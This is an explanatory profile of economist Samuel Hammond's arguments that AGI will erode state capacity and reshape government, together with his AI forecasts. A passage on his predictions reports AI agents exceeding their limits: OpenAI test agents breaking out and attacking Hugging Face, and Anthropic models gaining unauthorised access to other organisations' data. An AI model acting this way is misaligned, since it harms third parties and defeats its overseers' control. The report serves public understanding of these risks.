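# Samuel Hammond on AGI, state capacity and regime change

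## Who is Samuel Hammond, and where does he stand?

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian economist who works on AI policy in Washington. He is chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank, and directs its AI work. He also writes a newsletter called Second Best. Hammond is more interested in what happens to courts, agencies and legislatures once everybody can use AI than in what the systems themselves might do, which is the subject of much of the AI safety debate.

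His main thesis is that powerful AI will overturn the institutions of government even if it does what people tell it to do. Governments and firms are organized to cope with expensive lawsuits, employees who are hard to watch, and strangers who take time to find and bargain with. AI quickly reduces these problems, and private people and companies adopt it sooner than public bodies. Courts may then face more lawsuits than they can hear, private services may take over work that agencies do too slowly, and a government that sees its authority slipping may use AI for mass surveillance. Hammond set this out in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a multi-part essay that FAI republished from his newsletter, and has developed it since.

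Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people can. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, such as collecting a tax or running a programme. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond described a harm that involves no failure of alignment, in which a man sets an AI agent on his former girlfriend and it copies itself and torments her exactly as he asked. Developers can train a model to refuse such a request, so the example works best for models that anyone can download and alter. But it shows that he thinks the trouble comes from people who want incompatible things and suddenly have the means to get them.

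### Career

Hammond's official biography, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026), lists a degree from Saint Mary's University in Canada and master's degrees in economics from Carleton and George Mason universities. He worked for the Canadian government as a regional development economist. In 2015 he moved to Washington for a graduate fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason. He then went to the Niskanen Center, a think tank that supports both markets and social insurance, and rose to director of social policy. He is still a senior fellow there.

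He next worked for the Lincoln Network, which had begun in 2014 by holding events to bring Silicon Valley and Washington together. *Lincoln Welcomes Samuel Hammond as Senior Economist* announced his appointment and already listed state capacity and AI's effect on American institutions in his portfolio. The network became FAI on 25 April 2023, as Graves and Johnson (2023) explained in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*, and started its AI programme the same month.

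The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) takes money from both sides of most arguments that Hammond joins. Its *About* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the venture firm a16z as supporters, along with Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pay for AI safety work, and conservative donors such as the Sarah Scaife Foundation. FAI lets its staff disagree with one another in public and generally takes no institutional position, so Hammond's views are his own.

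His ideas have reached people well outside the political right. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology, told him in the 2025 interview that a colleague had borrowed from one of Hammond's talks for a TED talk. MATS's *Samuel Hammond* lists him as a mentor in the programme, which trains new AI safety researchers, with forecasting and "structural risk" among his subjects. With FAI, he also started a six-week fellowship on AI for policy staff in Washington.

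### Markets and social insurance

Hammond's work on welfare, like his later work on AI, argues that when institutions fail to absorb a shock, politics turns against whatever people blame for it. Hammond (2018), in *The Free-Market Welfare State*, started from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's fear that capitalism, by constantly destroying old industries, would produce movements that stifled it. His American example was the "China shock", the surge of imports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which destroyed nearly two million jobs in manufacturing and related services. In the most exposed regions, disability insurance responded more than twice as strongly as unemployment insurance and trade assistance combined, although it restricts claimants' ability to work. Hammond linked the resulting anger to the campaigns of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. He also noted that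 automation and productivity growth had eliminated nearly four times as many manufacturing jobs as Chinese trade in the decade after 1999, and named AI among the bigger disruptions to come.

The remedy depends on separating two kinds of state that American politics usually combines. An "interventionist state" protects people by controlling the market, through rent control, occupational licences or aid to failing industries. A "social insurance state" leaves the market mostly alone and insures the people who lose from it. Hammond's model of the second is Denmark, which has few statutory labour laws and generous support for the unemployed, and where one person in five changes jobs each year. When the turbine maker Vestas laid off about a sixth of its workforce in 2012 and asked for a bailout, the energy minister refused. Hammond thinks a government can refuse when pensions do not depend on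 a firm's survival. Washington found it much harder to refuse General Motors in 2008, when the company had $100 billion in unfunded pension obligations.

Hammond plotted rich countries' economic freedom, measured by the Heritage Foundation's index without its measures of government size, against the income that their social programmes guarantee. The two rise together. This correlation cannot establish whether social insurance keeps markets free or whether orderly, trusting countries manage both, and Hammond traced the Danish system to a century-old bargain between labour and capital. He also cited a finding by the economist Gareth Olds that comes closer to explaining how insurance could support markets. American households that became eligible for food stamps in the mid-2000s were 20 percent more likely to start a business, whether or not they took the benefit, as one would expect if they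 valued it as insurance.

Some free-marketeers accepted part of Hammond's argument. *Free market welfare not this*, the Adam Smith Institute's reply to one of his earlier articles, stated a major disagreement but accepted that public spending and regulation need not go together.

In this period Hammond also picked up the economist Tyler Cowen's "paradox of libertarianism", the idea that free markets make nations rich and rich nations then spend more on government. He was still citing it in 2025, by then as a reason to expect AI to bring new institutions.

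The name Second Best is also a term from welfare economics. Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2003) traces it to a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. They showed that if one condition for the best possible outcome cannot be met, meeting as many of the others as possible may make the outcome worse. The textbook example is a monopoly that pollutes. Monopolists produce too little, which also limits pollution, so breaking up the firm without taxing pollution can leave everyone worse off. Hammond uses the phrase to describe a broader outlook. In *AI and Leviathan*, he sided with the liberals who see "no ideal solutions, only second-best trade-offs", against those who would redesign society from first principles.

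### From anarchism to the capable state

Hammond writes in *AI and Leviathan* that he was an anarchist through his teenage years. He read the libertarian anarchist David Friedman and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and took eBay and Wikipedia as proof that people could govern themselves online. He also admired the Extropians, techno-libertarians who from the late 1990s argued on internet forums about superintelligence, life extension and the right government for Mars. He counts among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who became leading theorists of AI risk, and the cryptocurrency pioneers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo.

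He changed his mind by thinking through what would happen if small, voluntary jurisdictions replaced the state. Agreements between them would be costly to negotiate and enforce, so a strong jurisdiction could conquer a weak neighbour instead. The survivors would merge for safety, harmonise their laws and sign treaties with the rivals they could not absorb. They would eventually rebuild the nation-state, much as Europe built it on its way out of feudalism. He concluded that anarchy would not last "absent dramatic technological change", but he now suspects that AI is such a change.

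The second step concerned liberty. Hammond argues that in the Middle Ages, liberty in any rich sense meant a lord's right to run his own estate, and that individual rights and the impersonal rule of law arrived with centralised states that could tax and administer. Strong states have also produced the worst tyrannies, so he turned to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They describe a "narrow corridor" between despotism and a state too weak to protect anyone, where state and society check each other. Hammond compares Switzerland and Afghanistan. Both have mountains and strong local loyalties, but Swiss decentralisation rests on a working legal order, whereas Afghanistan's weak state left an opening for the Taliban to supply order by force.

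This history explains his awkward relation to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the movement for developing AI as fast as possible. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, dates its launch to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos. According to RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026), the movement holds that faster technology is the best way to solve most cultural problems, and that governments should therefore deregulate AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology. Hammond calls the movement the heirs of the Extropians and claims kinship with it. He shares its impatience with existing rules, but told the Center for Humane Technology that he would like both a "jubilee" on regulation in most sectors and more rigorous oversight of the companies developing AGI. An accelerationist who sees the state mainly as an obstacle has little reason to want that oversight, or to worry about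 the state breaking down. Hammond, who calls himself a "techno-realist", does worry, because he thinks liberty would be lost if it did.

### The right and Trump

Hammond's position on the American right has changed. In 2018 he described Trump as an anti-market, anti-welfare president whose first term had been "a disaster for an individual's ability to plan". Hammond (2024) backed Trump in *The EA Case for Trump 2024*. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation. Hammond shares several of its policy aims but finds its utilitarian philosophy incomplete.

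Much of the essay is about innovation. Hammond praises Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's vaccine programme, which by one estimate directly saved 140,000 American lives, and attacks Kamala Harris's plan to cap drug prices. His argument about AI is more original. He wrote that Democrats are a coalition of interest groups, while Republicans are a vehicle for an ideology. The dangers of AGI were still mostly theoretical and no established lobby had formed around them, so he argued that Republicans, as the party that acts on ideas, would respond better. He added that he had sat on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, and that it took the risks of AGI seriously, though readers had to take his word for that. The absence of a lobby was also unlikely to last, because AI companies had so much money at stake in the rules.

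The early results did not support Hammond's case for Trump. *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, a review from spring 2025, pointed out that Trump had immediately repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI. A poll Hammond had cited as evidence of cross-party concern found 69 percent of voters in favour of that order, including 64 percent of Republicans. The reviewer acknowledged that Hammond had got the focus on China he wanted. Hammond conceded that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail", the bad end of the range of outcomes, but held that it was "too soon to tell".

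His remaining reason for hope was the prospect of government reform. He told the Center for Humane Technology that he saw the administration as attempting a constitutional reset, like those under Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, and that someone had to be able to reorganise the bureaucracy before AI arrived in force. He called DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting and technology team, "a huge mixed bag" and distanced himself from some of Trump's commitments on trade and immigration. So he supports the president more for his capacity to disrupt than for his programme. That is a gamble by the standard of Hammond's own 2018 paper, which counted trade wars among the marks of the reactionary populism that makes it hard for people to plan.

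### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

On 2 November 2026 FAI renamed its AI policy programme Super Intelligence Policy, with Hammond as its director. He gave two main reasons for the new name in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*. The first was that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess engines to spam filters, and he wanted a term for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several respects and may soon do so in all. The second was that such agents need their own policy field. He argued that treating them as a continuation of the disputes over social media algorithms would be a category mistake, because a familiar technology acquires new properties at sufficient scale. His examples of the new problems included threats to public-key encryption and agents with "secret loyalties" working on government systems.

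President Trump adopted the phrase "Super Intelligence" on 29 September, about five weeks before FAI's announcement, as Clark (2026) reported in *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence*. He ordered the government to use it and posted that anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" is "THE ENEMY!", according to Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026), which treated the change as rebranding for an unpopular product. In early October he named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

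Official usage is much looser than Hammond's definition. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever Washington used to call AI, including data-centre permits from 2025 and lessons for schoolchildren. Hammond urged the administration to distinguish frontier systems from "any old algorithm", but he rather undercut this advice in a postscript offering a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI" on every page the user visits. Superintelligence has usually meant AI that far exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain, but in Hammond's writing since November 2026, "Super Intelligence" includes systems that people already use.

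## Why does he expect AI to change the form of government?

Hammond published the first three parts of *AI and Leviathan* in August and September 2023. They begin with a thought experiment about privacy, then give a theory of why governments do some jobs and leave others to the market, and end with what may happen when AI changes the costs behind that division.

### The x-ray glasses

In Part I of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond imagines that cheap glasses suddenly let anyone see through walls and clothing, even in old photographs. The glasses have good uses, such as spotting a friend's cancer early, but they also destroy privacy without anyone breaking in, because people built their homes and chose their clothes assuming that others could see only visible light.

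Society could respond to the x-ray glasses in three ways. People could change their norms and stop minding nudity. They could adapt by wearing lead underwear and building thicker walls. Or the government could restrict the glasses, which would take an authority strong enough to inspect what everyone wears on their face. Hammond calls this authority an "x-ray Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign powerful enough to keep order.

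An agreement not to use the glasses would not last. Hammond describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing an option that leaves everyone worse off if they all choose it. Someone who abstains gives up the benefits of looking at others, who can still look at them. Soon everyone has the glasses, including people who would have preferred a world without them.

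The glasses stand for AI, and Hammond thinks the comparison is almost literal. AI can already locate bodies in a room from how they disturb a wifi signal, identify people by their gait, and work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

Most people would never do serious harm with such tools, but Hammond argues that a few people can change the rules for everyone by misusing them. He takes this idea from the writer Nassim Taleb, who calls it the "minority rule". Fewer than 2 percent of Americans have a peanut allergy, for example, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. After 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the United States fortified its airports and passed the Patriot Act, and Americans got used to being searched. Hammond considers this an overreaction, and the measures remained after the fear had faded. If AI makes dangerous misuse possible everywhere,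 he expects ordinary shared spaces to become more like airports. How much they change depends on whether defences keep up, so he favours faster work on defensive AI over a pause.

### Coase and the taxi

The economist Ronald Coase asked why firms hire employees when they could contract for the same work on the market. He answered that using the market has transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcing agreements. Contractors are hard to monitor and do not always deliver what the customer wanted. A company does the work itself when managing contractors costs more than running a department.

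In Part II of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond applies the same reasoning to the state. Private companies could build roads, but a road affects too many competing interests for a company to bargain with each one. A government could also create property rights over the air and let factories negotiate with the people who breathe their smoke, but taxing the smoke is cheaper. Companies that do the wrong things in-house lose money and may go bankrupt. Governments face weaker pressure of the same kind from bondholders, voters and, in extreme cases, rebels.

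If this is right, the proper size of the state depends partly on technology. AI agents that can find the parties to a dispute, bargain for them and check that they keep their agreements would make some public arrangements unnecessary. But the state could also grow, because AI makes it easier for a ministry to monitor its own staff and the firms it regulates, which is a reason for it to take on more. Hammond admits that whether bureaucracies will expand is "another question".

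His best worked example, in Part III, is the taxi. Cities used to license taxis, partly because a passenger at the kerb had no other way to judge the driver. Smartphones made it easy to match riders with drivers, customer ratings took over much of the quality control, and software set the fares. By Hammond's figures, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. He calls this a regime change in miniature, since control of the market passed from a public commission to competing companies with their own scoring systems.

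Hammond overstates how much control passed from the city to the ride-hailing companies. The companies took over matching and pricing, but New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission still licenses their drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of their cars and adopted a minimum pay rule for drivers.

### Railways and printing presses

Hammond's best evidence that monitoring costs shape governments comes from Mastrorocco and Teso (2023), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*. The two economists digitised 15,801 pages of a biennial register of federal employees, covering 1817 to 1905 but not the Post Office. Early in the period, Washington could barely supervise a customs collector or land agent hundreds of miles away, so it hired people whom politicians trusted, often through friends and party connections. The supply of such people limited how far the government could grow.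 Railways and telegraphs made supervision easier, and this first version of the study used the spread of both.

The published version, by Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), relies on railways alone. Railways also made places richer, and richer places attract tax collectors, so Mastrorocco and Teso compared counties with similar amounts of new track and similar gains in market access but different changes in travel time to Washington. Adams and Medina counties in Ohio, for instance, gained no track between 1840 and 1860 and had about equal gains in market access. But in the 1840s, travel time to Washington fell 20 percent from Medina and only 4 percent from Adams.

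If travel times to Washington had stayed at their 1820 level, the paper estimates, about 24 percent fewer counties would have had a federal presence in the early 1900s. Faster travel to New York or Chicago made no such difference. The federal presence grew mainly in managerial and clerical jobs and in tax offices, where cheating is hard to detect from afar. Turnover among white-collar staff also fell. The paper acknowledges that railways may also have helped Washington solve local problems. Much other research attributes the growth of states to the need to pay for wars.

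This is good evidence for Hammond's premise, but it does not support his conclusion that governments will weaken. Easier monitoring made the federal government larger and less dependent on patronage. The study is also about a government monitoring its own officials, while much of Hammond's argument is about monitoring everyone else. To explain why AI would weaken the state, he needs a separate reason to think that private bodies will gain more from AI than governments will.

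Hammond's other precedent, the printing press, has similar problems. He argues that a surge in printing helped English dissenters find one another in the decades before the Civil War, and that this became even easier when Parliament's control of the press "all but collapsed in 1643". But censorship had broken down in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that enforced it. The fighting began in 1642, and in 1643 Parliament brought licensing back. The flood of pamphlets was therefore partly a result of the political crisis. Historians also stress causes that had less to do with print, such as Charles I's shortage of money and the revolts against him in Scotland and Ireland. Hammond acknowledges that the causes were complex, and his claim about the long run is more plausible. Printed laws and records helped the modern nation-state consolidate, although this is another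 case of states getting stronger.

In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, Hammond writes that the agricultural revolution, printing and industrialisation all brought regime changes "to varying degrees". His definition of regime change covers any replacement of one institutional order by another, even if no government falls. It therefore includes both the revolution in Russia and the New Deal in the United States as results of industrialisation. The pattern is a reason to expect large institutional changes from AI, but it is little help in predicting whether they will be violent.

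### Why private bodies would gain more

Hammond gives two reasons why AI would favour private bodies over liberal governments. The first is constitutional. If AI made lie detectors almost infallible, a suspect could still refuse the test under the Fifth Amendment, which protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves. Federal law also stops employers from compelling lie-detector tests, but Hammond thinks that ban would become unenforceable once a secret recording of someone's face was enough to detect a lie. People already let casinos track how much they drink and comedy clubs confiscate their phones at the door, though they would resent the state doing the same. Limits on the state may therefore move surveillance into private hands without reducing it.

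The second reason is that the private sector can adopt AI faster than government can. An American agency that wants to change how it works has to deal with procurement rules, judicial review, public-sector unions and procedures accumulated over generations, while a company can often buy the software and start using it. AI therefore reaches the people who file lawsuits and tax returns before it reaches the officials who process them. Regulators receive more filings than they can read. Courts triage their cases, and commercial disputes move to private arbitration. Tax revenue falls as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants make returns harder to audit. As public services get worse, more people pay for private ones.

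A government that notices the threat to its authority may clamp down with cameras and social credit scores, which Hammond calls an AI Leviathan. One that reacts too slowly may collapse, or shrink to a few core functions while airports, platforms and gated towns protect and regulate their members. He calls this second outcome "techno-feudalism" and treats it as the default for the United States.

Hammond sees some advantages in techno-feudalism. Private providers have reputations to protect and competitors to worry about, and customers who dislike the rules can leave. But leaving a town is much harder than leaving a casino when the alternative is a countryside exposed to roving militias, as it is in his own scenario. Techno-feudalism also may not last. His own argument against anarchism implies that strong jurisdictions would absorb weak ones, and in Part III strong states use AI to conquer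 their failed neighbours.

### Both sides of the corridor

Hammond wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) with Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration, and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind. The paper starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent Leviathan". In 2023 Hammond had expected a net weakening of liberal governments. The paper makes this prediction conditional: the state loses legitimacy if AGI spreads faster among private groups than in government, and may become despotic if it can use AGI without adequate constraints.

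Hammond and his co-authors take the idea of "legibility" from the political scientist James C. Scott. A state can regulate only what it can measure, which is why it registers births and demands financial accounts. AGI could let a state analyse camera feeds and payments as they happen. But AGI could also help citizens build convoluted financial structures and false identities, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than anyone can follow. Digital money has already had both effects. Electronic payments helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, and cryptocurrencies opened new routes for money laundering.

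AGI would also change how government works internally, because "artificial bureaucrats" could take over work that now depends on an official's judgement. The paper argues that this could be fairer. The American tax authority audits many poor claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit because their returns are simple enough for its rule-based software. A more capable system could allow for minor discrepancies and audit the complicated returns of the rich. But if one system makes the decisions, whoever controls it controls all of them, whereas in a department of human officials some might refuse an improper order. The paper suggests that this centralisation may be the most important danger.

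Better enforcement can be a problem even when officials are honest, because many laws rely on incomplete enforcement. In 2022 the American road-safety regulator had Tesla recall its self-driving software because the cars rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same, and a traffic officer can let it pass, but software makes every instance visible to the regulator. The paper warns that perfect enforcement could make old laws oppressive, though it might also push legislatures to rewrite them.

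### Automated filings and the welfare state

Hammond discussed perfect enforcement again in *Can Liberal Democracy Survive AGI?* (2026), an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He also compared the flood of automated filings to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overwhelm a website with requests. The comparison fits even if every claim is legitimate, because a court with a fixed number of judges still cannot hear them all.

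His model for coping is Estonia's "government-as-API". An API is an interface that lets one program use another, so a citizen's AI agent could deal directly with the government's systems, which would process its claims automatically. Estonia is encouraging proof that a democracy can digitise its services, but it has only about 1.3 million people and rebuilt its state after 1991. Washington has far more old systems to replace.

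The interview also covered whether twentieth-century social democracy depended on the technology of its time. The 2025 paper gives a reason to think it did. Factory employment made mass movements easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies responded with social security and formal collective bargaining. If AI does most of the work, workers may lose that bargaining power just as the state loses the tax revenue from their wages. Hammond's 2018 argument that free markets require social insurance assumed that the state could afford to provide it.

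Hammond offered the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government after scarcity, which is a worrying choice. When the interviewer raised the treatment of guest workers, he replied that conditions in Qatar were worse. A listener objected in the comments that the Emirates were probably supporting a militia in Sudan's civil war that is blamed for mass killings. The Emirates may show that a state with oil wealth can be generous to its citizens without depending on their labour, but the example gives non-citizens little reassurance.

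### Rebuilding the machinery

Hammond proposes that governments adopt AI themselves, give up the functions it makes obsolete and work out a new social contract. In the *Theses* he calls for "firmware-level" reforms (firmware is the built-in software that controls a device's hardware). He means changes to the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies, which determine whether an office can use AI well. He writes that Congress would have to be more productive than at any time since Franklin Roosevelt was president.

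The federal government began an inventory of AI uses in 2023 and collected more than 1,000. Bullock and colleagues found that most processed data or supported human decisions. None were agents that could complete varied and complex tasks on their own.

Hammond objected to a Biden White House directive on AI because he thought extra process and oversight would slow adoption and raise the risk of "systemic government failure". But the 2025 paper recommends human oversight, explainable systems and privacy-enhancing technologies, which can let an agency check one fact about a person without seeing the rest of their file. The two positions are compatible if the oversight is fast. The paper's example is Community Notes on X, where an open-source algorithm promotes corrections that users from different political camps find helpful. Judging a benefits claim or a tax return is harder, and someone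 outside the agency would still need the power to inspect the system.

### Objections

Many sceptics regard AI as a normal technology that will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work before they benefit. Bullock and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. But Hammond argued in 2023 that general-purpose AI would eventually learn a job by shadowing the person who does it, which would remove most of the difficulty of installing it.

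If AI spreads slowly, that weakens some parts of Hammond's argument more than others. A minority of prolific users could overwhelm a court with filings even if most people never used AI to file anything. But techno-feudalism requires millions of people to switch to private systems for schooling, security and settling disputes, and that could take long enough for governments to catch up.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that forecasts of permanent catastrophe underrate the institutions that have carried liberal societies through earlier predicted crises. They are criticizing the wider literature on humanity's long-term future, but the point applies to Hammond too. He agrees that free societies can reinvent themselves but disagrees about how much time they will have. He told the Center for Humane Technology that AGI should bring institutional change as large as that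 between pre-industrial and industrial society, and he expects it to happen much faster. The railway study covers almost ninety years, and Hammond does not think governments will have nearly that long to adapt.

A more serious objection is that Hammond's remedy, modernising the state, could supply the tools for the AI Leviathan he fears. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, soldiers and willing participants in government. An AI-run administration would need them less. *Liberalism Forever*, a Forethought interview about Goldstein and Salib's paper, warns that a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers might no longer need the support of any human coalition. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that checks and balances built for human speeds will automatically work at AI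 speeds.

Hammond's co-author Bullock writes in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that a government that adopts AI too slowly lets bad actors "run circles" around it, while one that moves too fast with too few safeguards risks becoming a surveillance state. Hammond adds that keeping a government weak does not protect people from it, since it may clamp down when threatened. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it does not show that the safeguards would hold. The 2025 paper would make artificial bureaucrats accountable to elected officials and the public, but the safeguards also have to stop elected officials who are determined to stay in power.

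## How soon and how dangerous did he expect AI to be, and what has happened?

Hammond's argument about institutions depends on how fast AI advances. If governments had fifty years to adjust to lower transaction costs, most would probably manage. In 2023 he expected AGI by about 2029 and thought it would be fairly easy to control. AI has since advanced at least as fast as he expected, but controlling it has proved harder than he thought.

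### Why he expected scaling to reach AGI

Hammond gave his reasons in Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, a repost of his 2023 interview with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. Developers train language models to predict human writing. He argued that because human brains produced that writing, a model that predicts it well enough must reproduce much of what a brain does. Hammond called computing power "the main unlock" because a model's errors shrink predictably as developers train it with more computation, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws.

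He admitted that something might still be missing. Developers freeze a model after training, for example, while people go on learning. But he didn't think he had to know how researchers would solve this. The economist Julian Simon didn't have to foresee fracking to expect that high oil prices would bring new supplies. Hammond likewise expected the rush of money and talent into AI to turn up the right mix of methods. The comparison is loose, since the missing idea may not exist.

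Part of this argument is what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The lesson is that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods into which experts have built their own knowledge. Hammond did not use the phrase, but he made the same point about language research, which had about a dozen specialities, such as parsing and summarising, until one kind of neural network, the transformer, replaced them all. He expected the same to happen in robotics, and cited Tesla's switch from separate detectors for lanes and stop signs to a single network.

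He also relied on "universality", the finding that networks trained separately, even on different data, often develop similar internal representations. Like the human visual system, a network trained on images detects edges and simple shapes in its early layers and more abstract features in deeper ones. Hammond's explanation is that information can be stored in many wasteful ways but only a few compact ones. Evolution kept the brain's energy use down, and training also favours simple solutions, so both may develop similar representations. The evidence is strongest for vision, and Hammond claimed only a weak form of universality.

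The date of 2029 comes from the "Direct Approach", a forecasting method from the research group Epoch AI. It uses a thought experiment in which a perfect judge reads a text word by word to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge can identify a poor model within a sentence, but has to read more of a better model's text because its errors are smaller. If the judge still couldn't tell after reading a text as long as a scientific paper, the model could in effect write the paper.

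If the model's avoidable error per word is *d*, the judge gains about *d* units of evidence from each word. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 4.6 units (the natural logarithm of 100), or roughly 4.6/*d* words. If *d* is 0.001, the judge must read 4,600 words, and halving *d* doubles that number. Scaling laws give the computation needed to make *d* small enough, and trends in spending and hardware give the year when developers could afford it. Hammond regarded that year as an upper bound because he expected researchers to find better methods than brute force.

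In Epoch's model, the most likely year for AGI was 2029, but the median was about 2036, so AGI had a roughly even chance of arriving later than that. Hammond built his scenario on 2029, which he said Epoch's researchers also favoured.

The Direct Approach covers only imitation. In his 2024 *Ninety-five theses on AI*, Hammond wrote that training on human text would converge on roughly human ability, and that going further would take other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at a task. He expected these methods to benefit from scale as soon as they worked, and thought the previous twelve months would be the slowest period of AI progress for the foreseeable future. These were good predictions. Later in 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and by November 2026 Hammond wrote that frontier models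 make "Fields Medal-worthy" discoveries in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars.

Docker objected that financial markets did not seem to be pricing in AGI. If investors expected it soon, they would borrow heavily to build data centres, while people who expected to become rich would save less, and both should push up real interest rates. Hammond replied that rates had already risen, perhaps partly because of AI, and that markets are slow to price in technological change. He cited Shutterstock, a stock-photo company whose market value had held steady even as image generators threatened its business. He was right about the direction of AI, but this reply lets him treat high rates as support for his view and attribute low rates to slow markets.

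### The scenario for 2024 to 2027

Part III of *AI and Leviathan*, which the Foundation for American Innovation republished in September 2023, turns these arguments into a scenario with dates. Hammond called it "informed speculation" and assumed that the American government "evolves minimally or not at all". Public institutions collapse in the scenario's later decades partly because of that assumption.

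His first claim was that most content on the internet would become synthetic within a few years. This is hard to judge because he did not say whether he meant most of what is published or most of what people read. A spam site can generate millions of pages that nobody opens. He also expected the news media and Hollywood to be the first to fight AI. Both did fight it, but Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when the essay came out. The New York Times sued OpenAI that December, and FAI published a brief in the copyright litigation against the company as late as October 2026.

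Hammond's prediction about escaped agents was more accurate. He wrote that "several weakly agentic AIs" would leak onto the internet and infect computers, reminding security experts of the Morris worm, which disabled much of the early internet in 1988. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fowler (2026) reported in *Fragments* that Anthropic then checked its own models and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Unlike the agents Hammond predicted, these were some of the strongest systems in existence, and they attacked particular targets rather than spreading from computer to computer.

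AI can now carry out cyberattacks. According to *AI #181*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity. Hammond expected such threats to set off a global rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications. Governments have tightened control over chip exports, but most large American data centres are still privately owned. He also predicted that websites would close themselves off to bots and data collectors. Reddit and Stack Overflow had already started restricting access in 2023, so he was mostly extending a trend he could already see.

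Hammond expected language models to automate much of the data collection, compliance and make-work in offices, with an economic effect like the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s. Large companies laid off many workers in that period, yet US unemployment was close to 4 percent by the end of the decade. A similar effect from AI would be hard to see in national unemployment figures, and layoff counts leave out jobs that companies never fill.

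### What came early, and what is still ahead

In Hammond's scenario, federal safety testing of frontier models comes between 2028 and 2031. Seven weeks after his essay, Joe Biden issued an executive order, since repealed, that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. By the summer of 2026, members of Congress had proposed bills to require published safety cases, incident reports, audits and a way to shut systems down quickly, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. The tests in Hammond's scenario check for bias and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules). By 2026 developers were also testing whether models could carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents escaped during one of those tests.

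Robotics also seems to be ahead of Hammond's schedule. In his scenario, a general model that can control a robot of any shape arrives between 2036 and 2039, although he told Docker it might come sooner. He pointed to an open-source robot dog, trained mostly in simulation, that could climb stairs and jump gaps. In March 2025 Google DeepMind launched Gemini Robotics, a general model that it adapted to several kinds of robot. This is a step towards what Hammond described, but his scenario also has manufacturers building such robots at scale, which would require factories and supply chains.

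It is too early to judge Hammond's forecast of AGI by 2029. In 2025 he told the Center for Humane Technology that AGI was "quite near". Frontier models now outperform specialists in mathematics and parts of programming but still make mistakes that most people would not, so the verdict may depend on how uneven an AGI's abilities can be. He expected the early 2030s to bring multi-billion-dollar start-ups with three founders, and patients who turn to grey markets because the drug regulator cannot keep up with new medicines. His claim that government will fail to keep pace cannot be tested until then.

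### Growth and jobs

In the scenario, economic growth passes 5 percent a year in the late 2030s, driven first by AI in services and then by robots. Nursing, teaching and policing get relatively more expensive because AI raises productivity faster in the rest of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Local governments then have to pay higher wages or use machines.

Hammond expects pay to become very unequal, as it did among American lawyers. In the early 1990s their incomes clustered around $60,000. By the 2000s a second cluster had appeared in the six figures, at large firms where a few partners directed many associates who used legal search engines. He expects AI to divide pay in other professions in the same way, with high pay for entrepreneurs and for people who direct teams of AIs. Many of the remaining office jobs would involve close monitoring, personal connections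 or celebrity.

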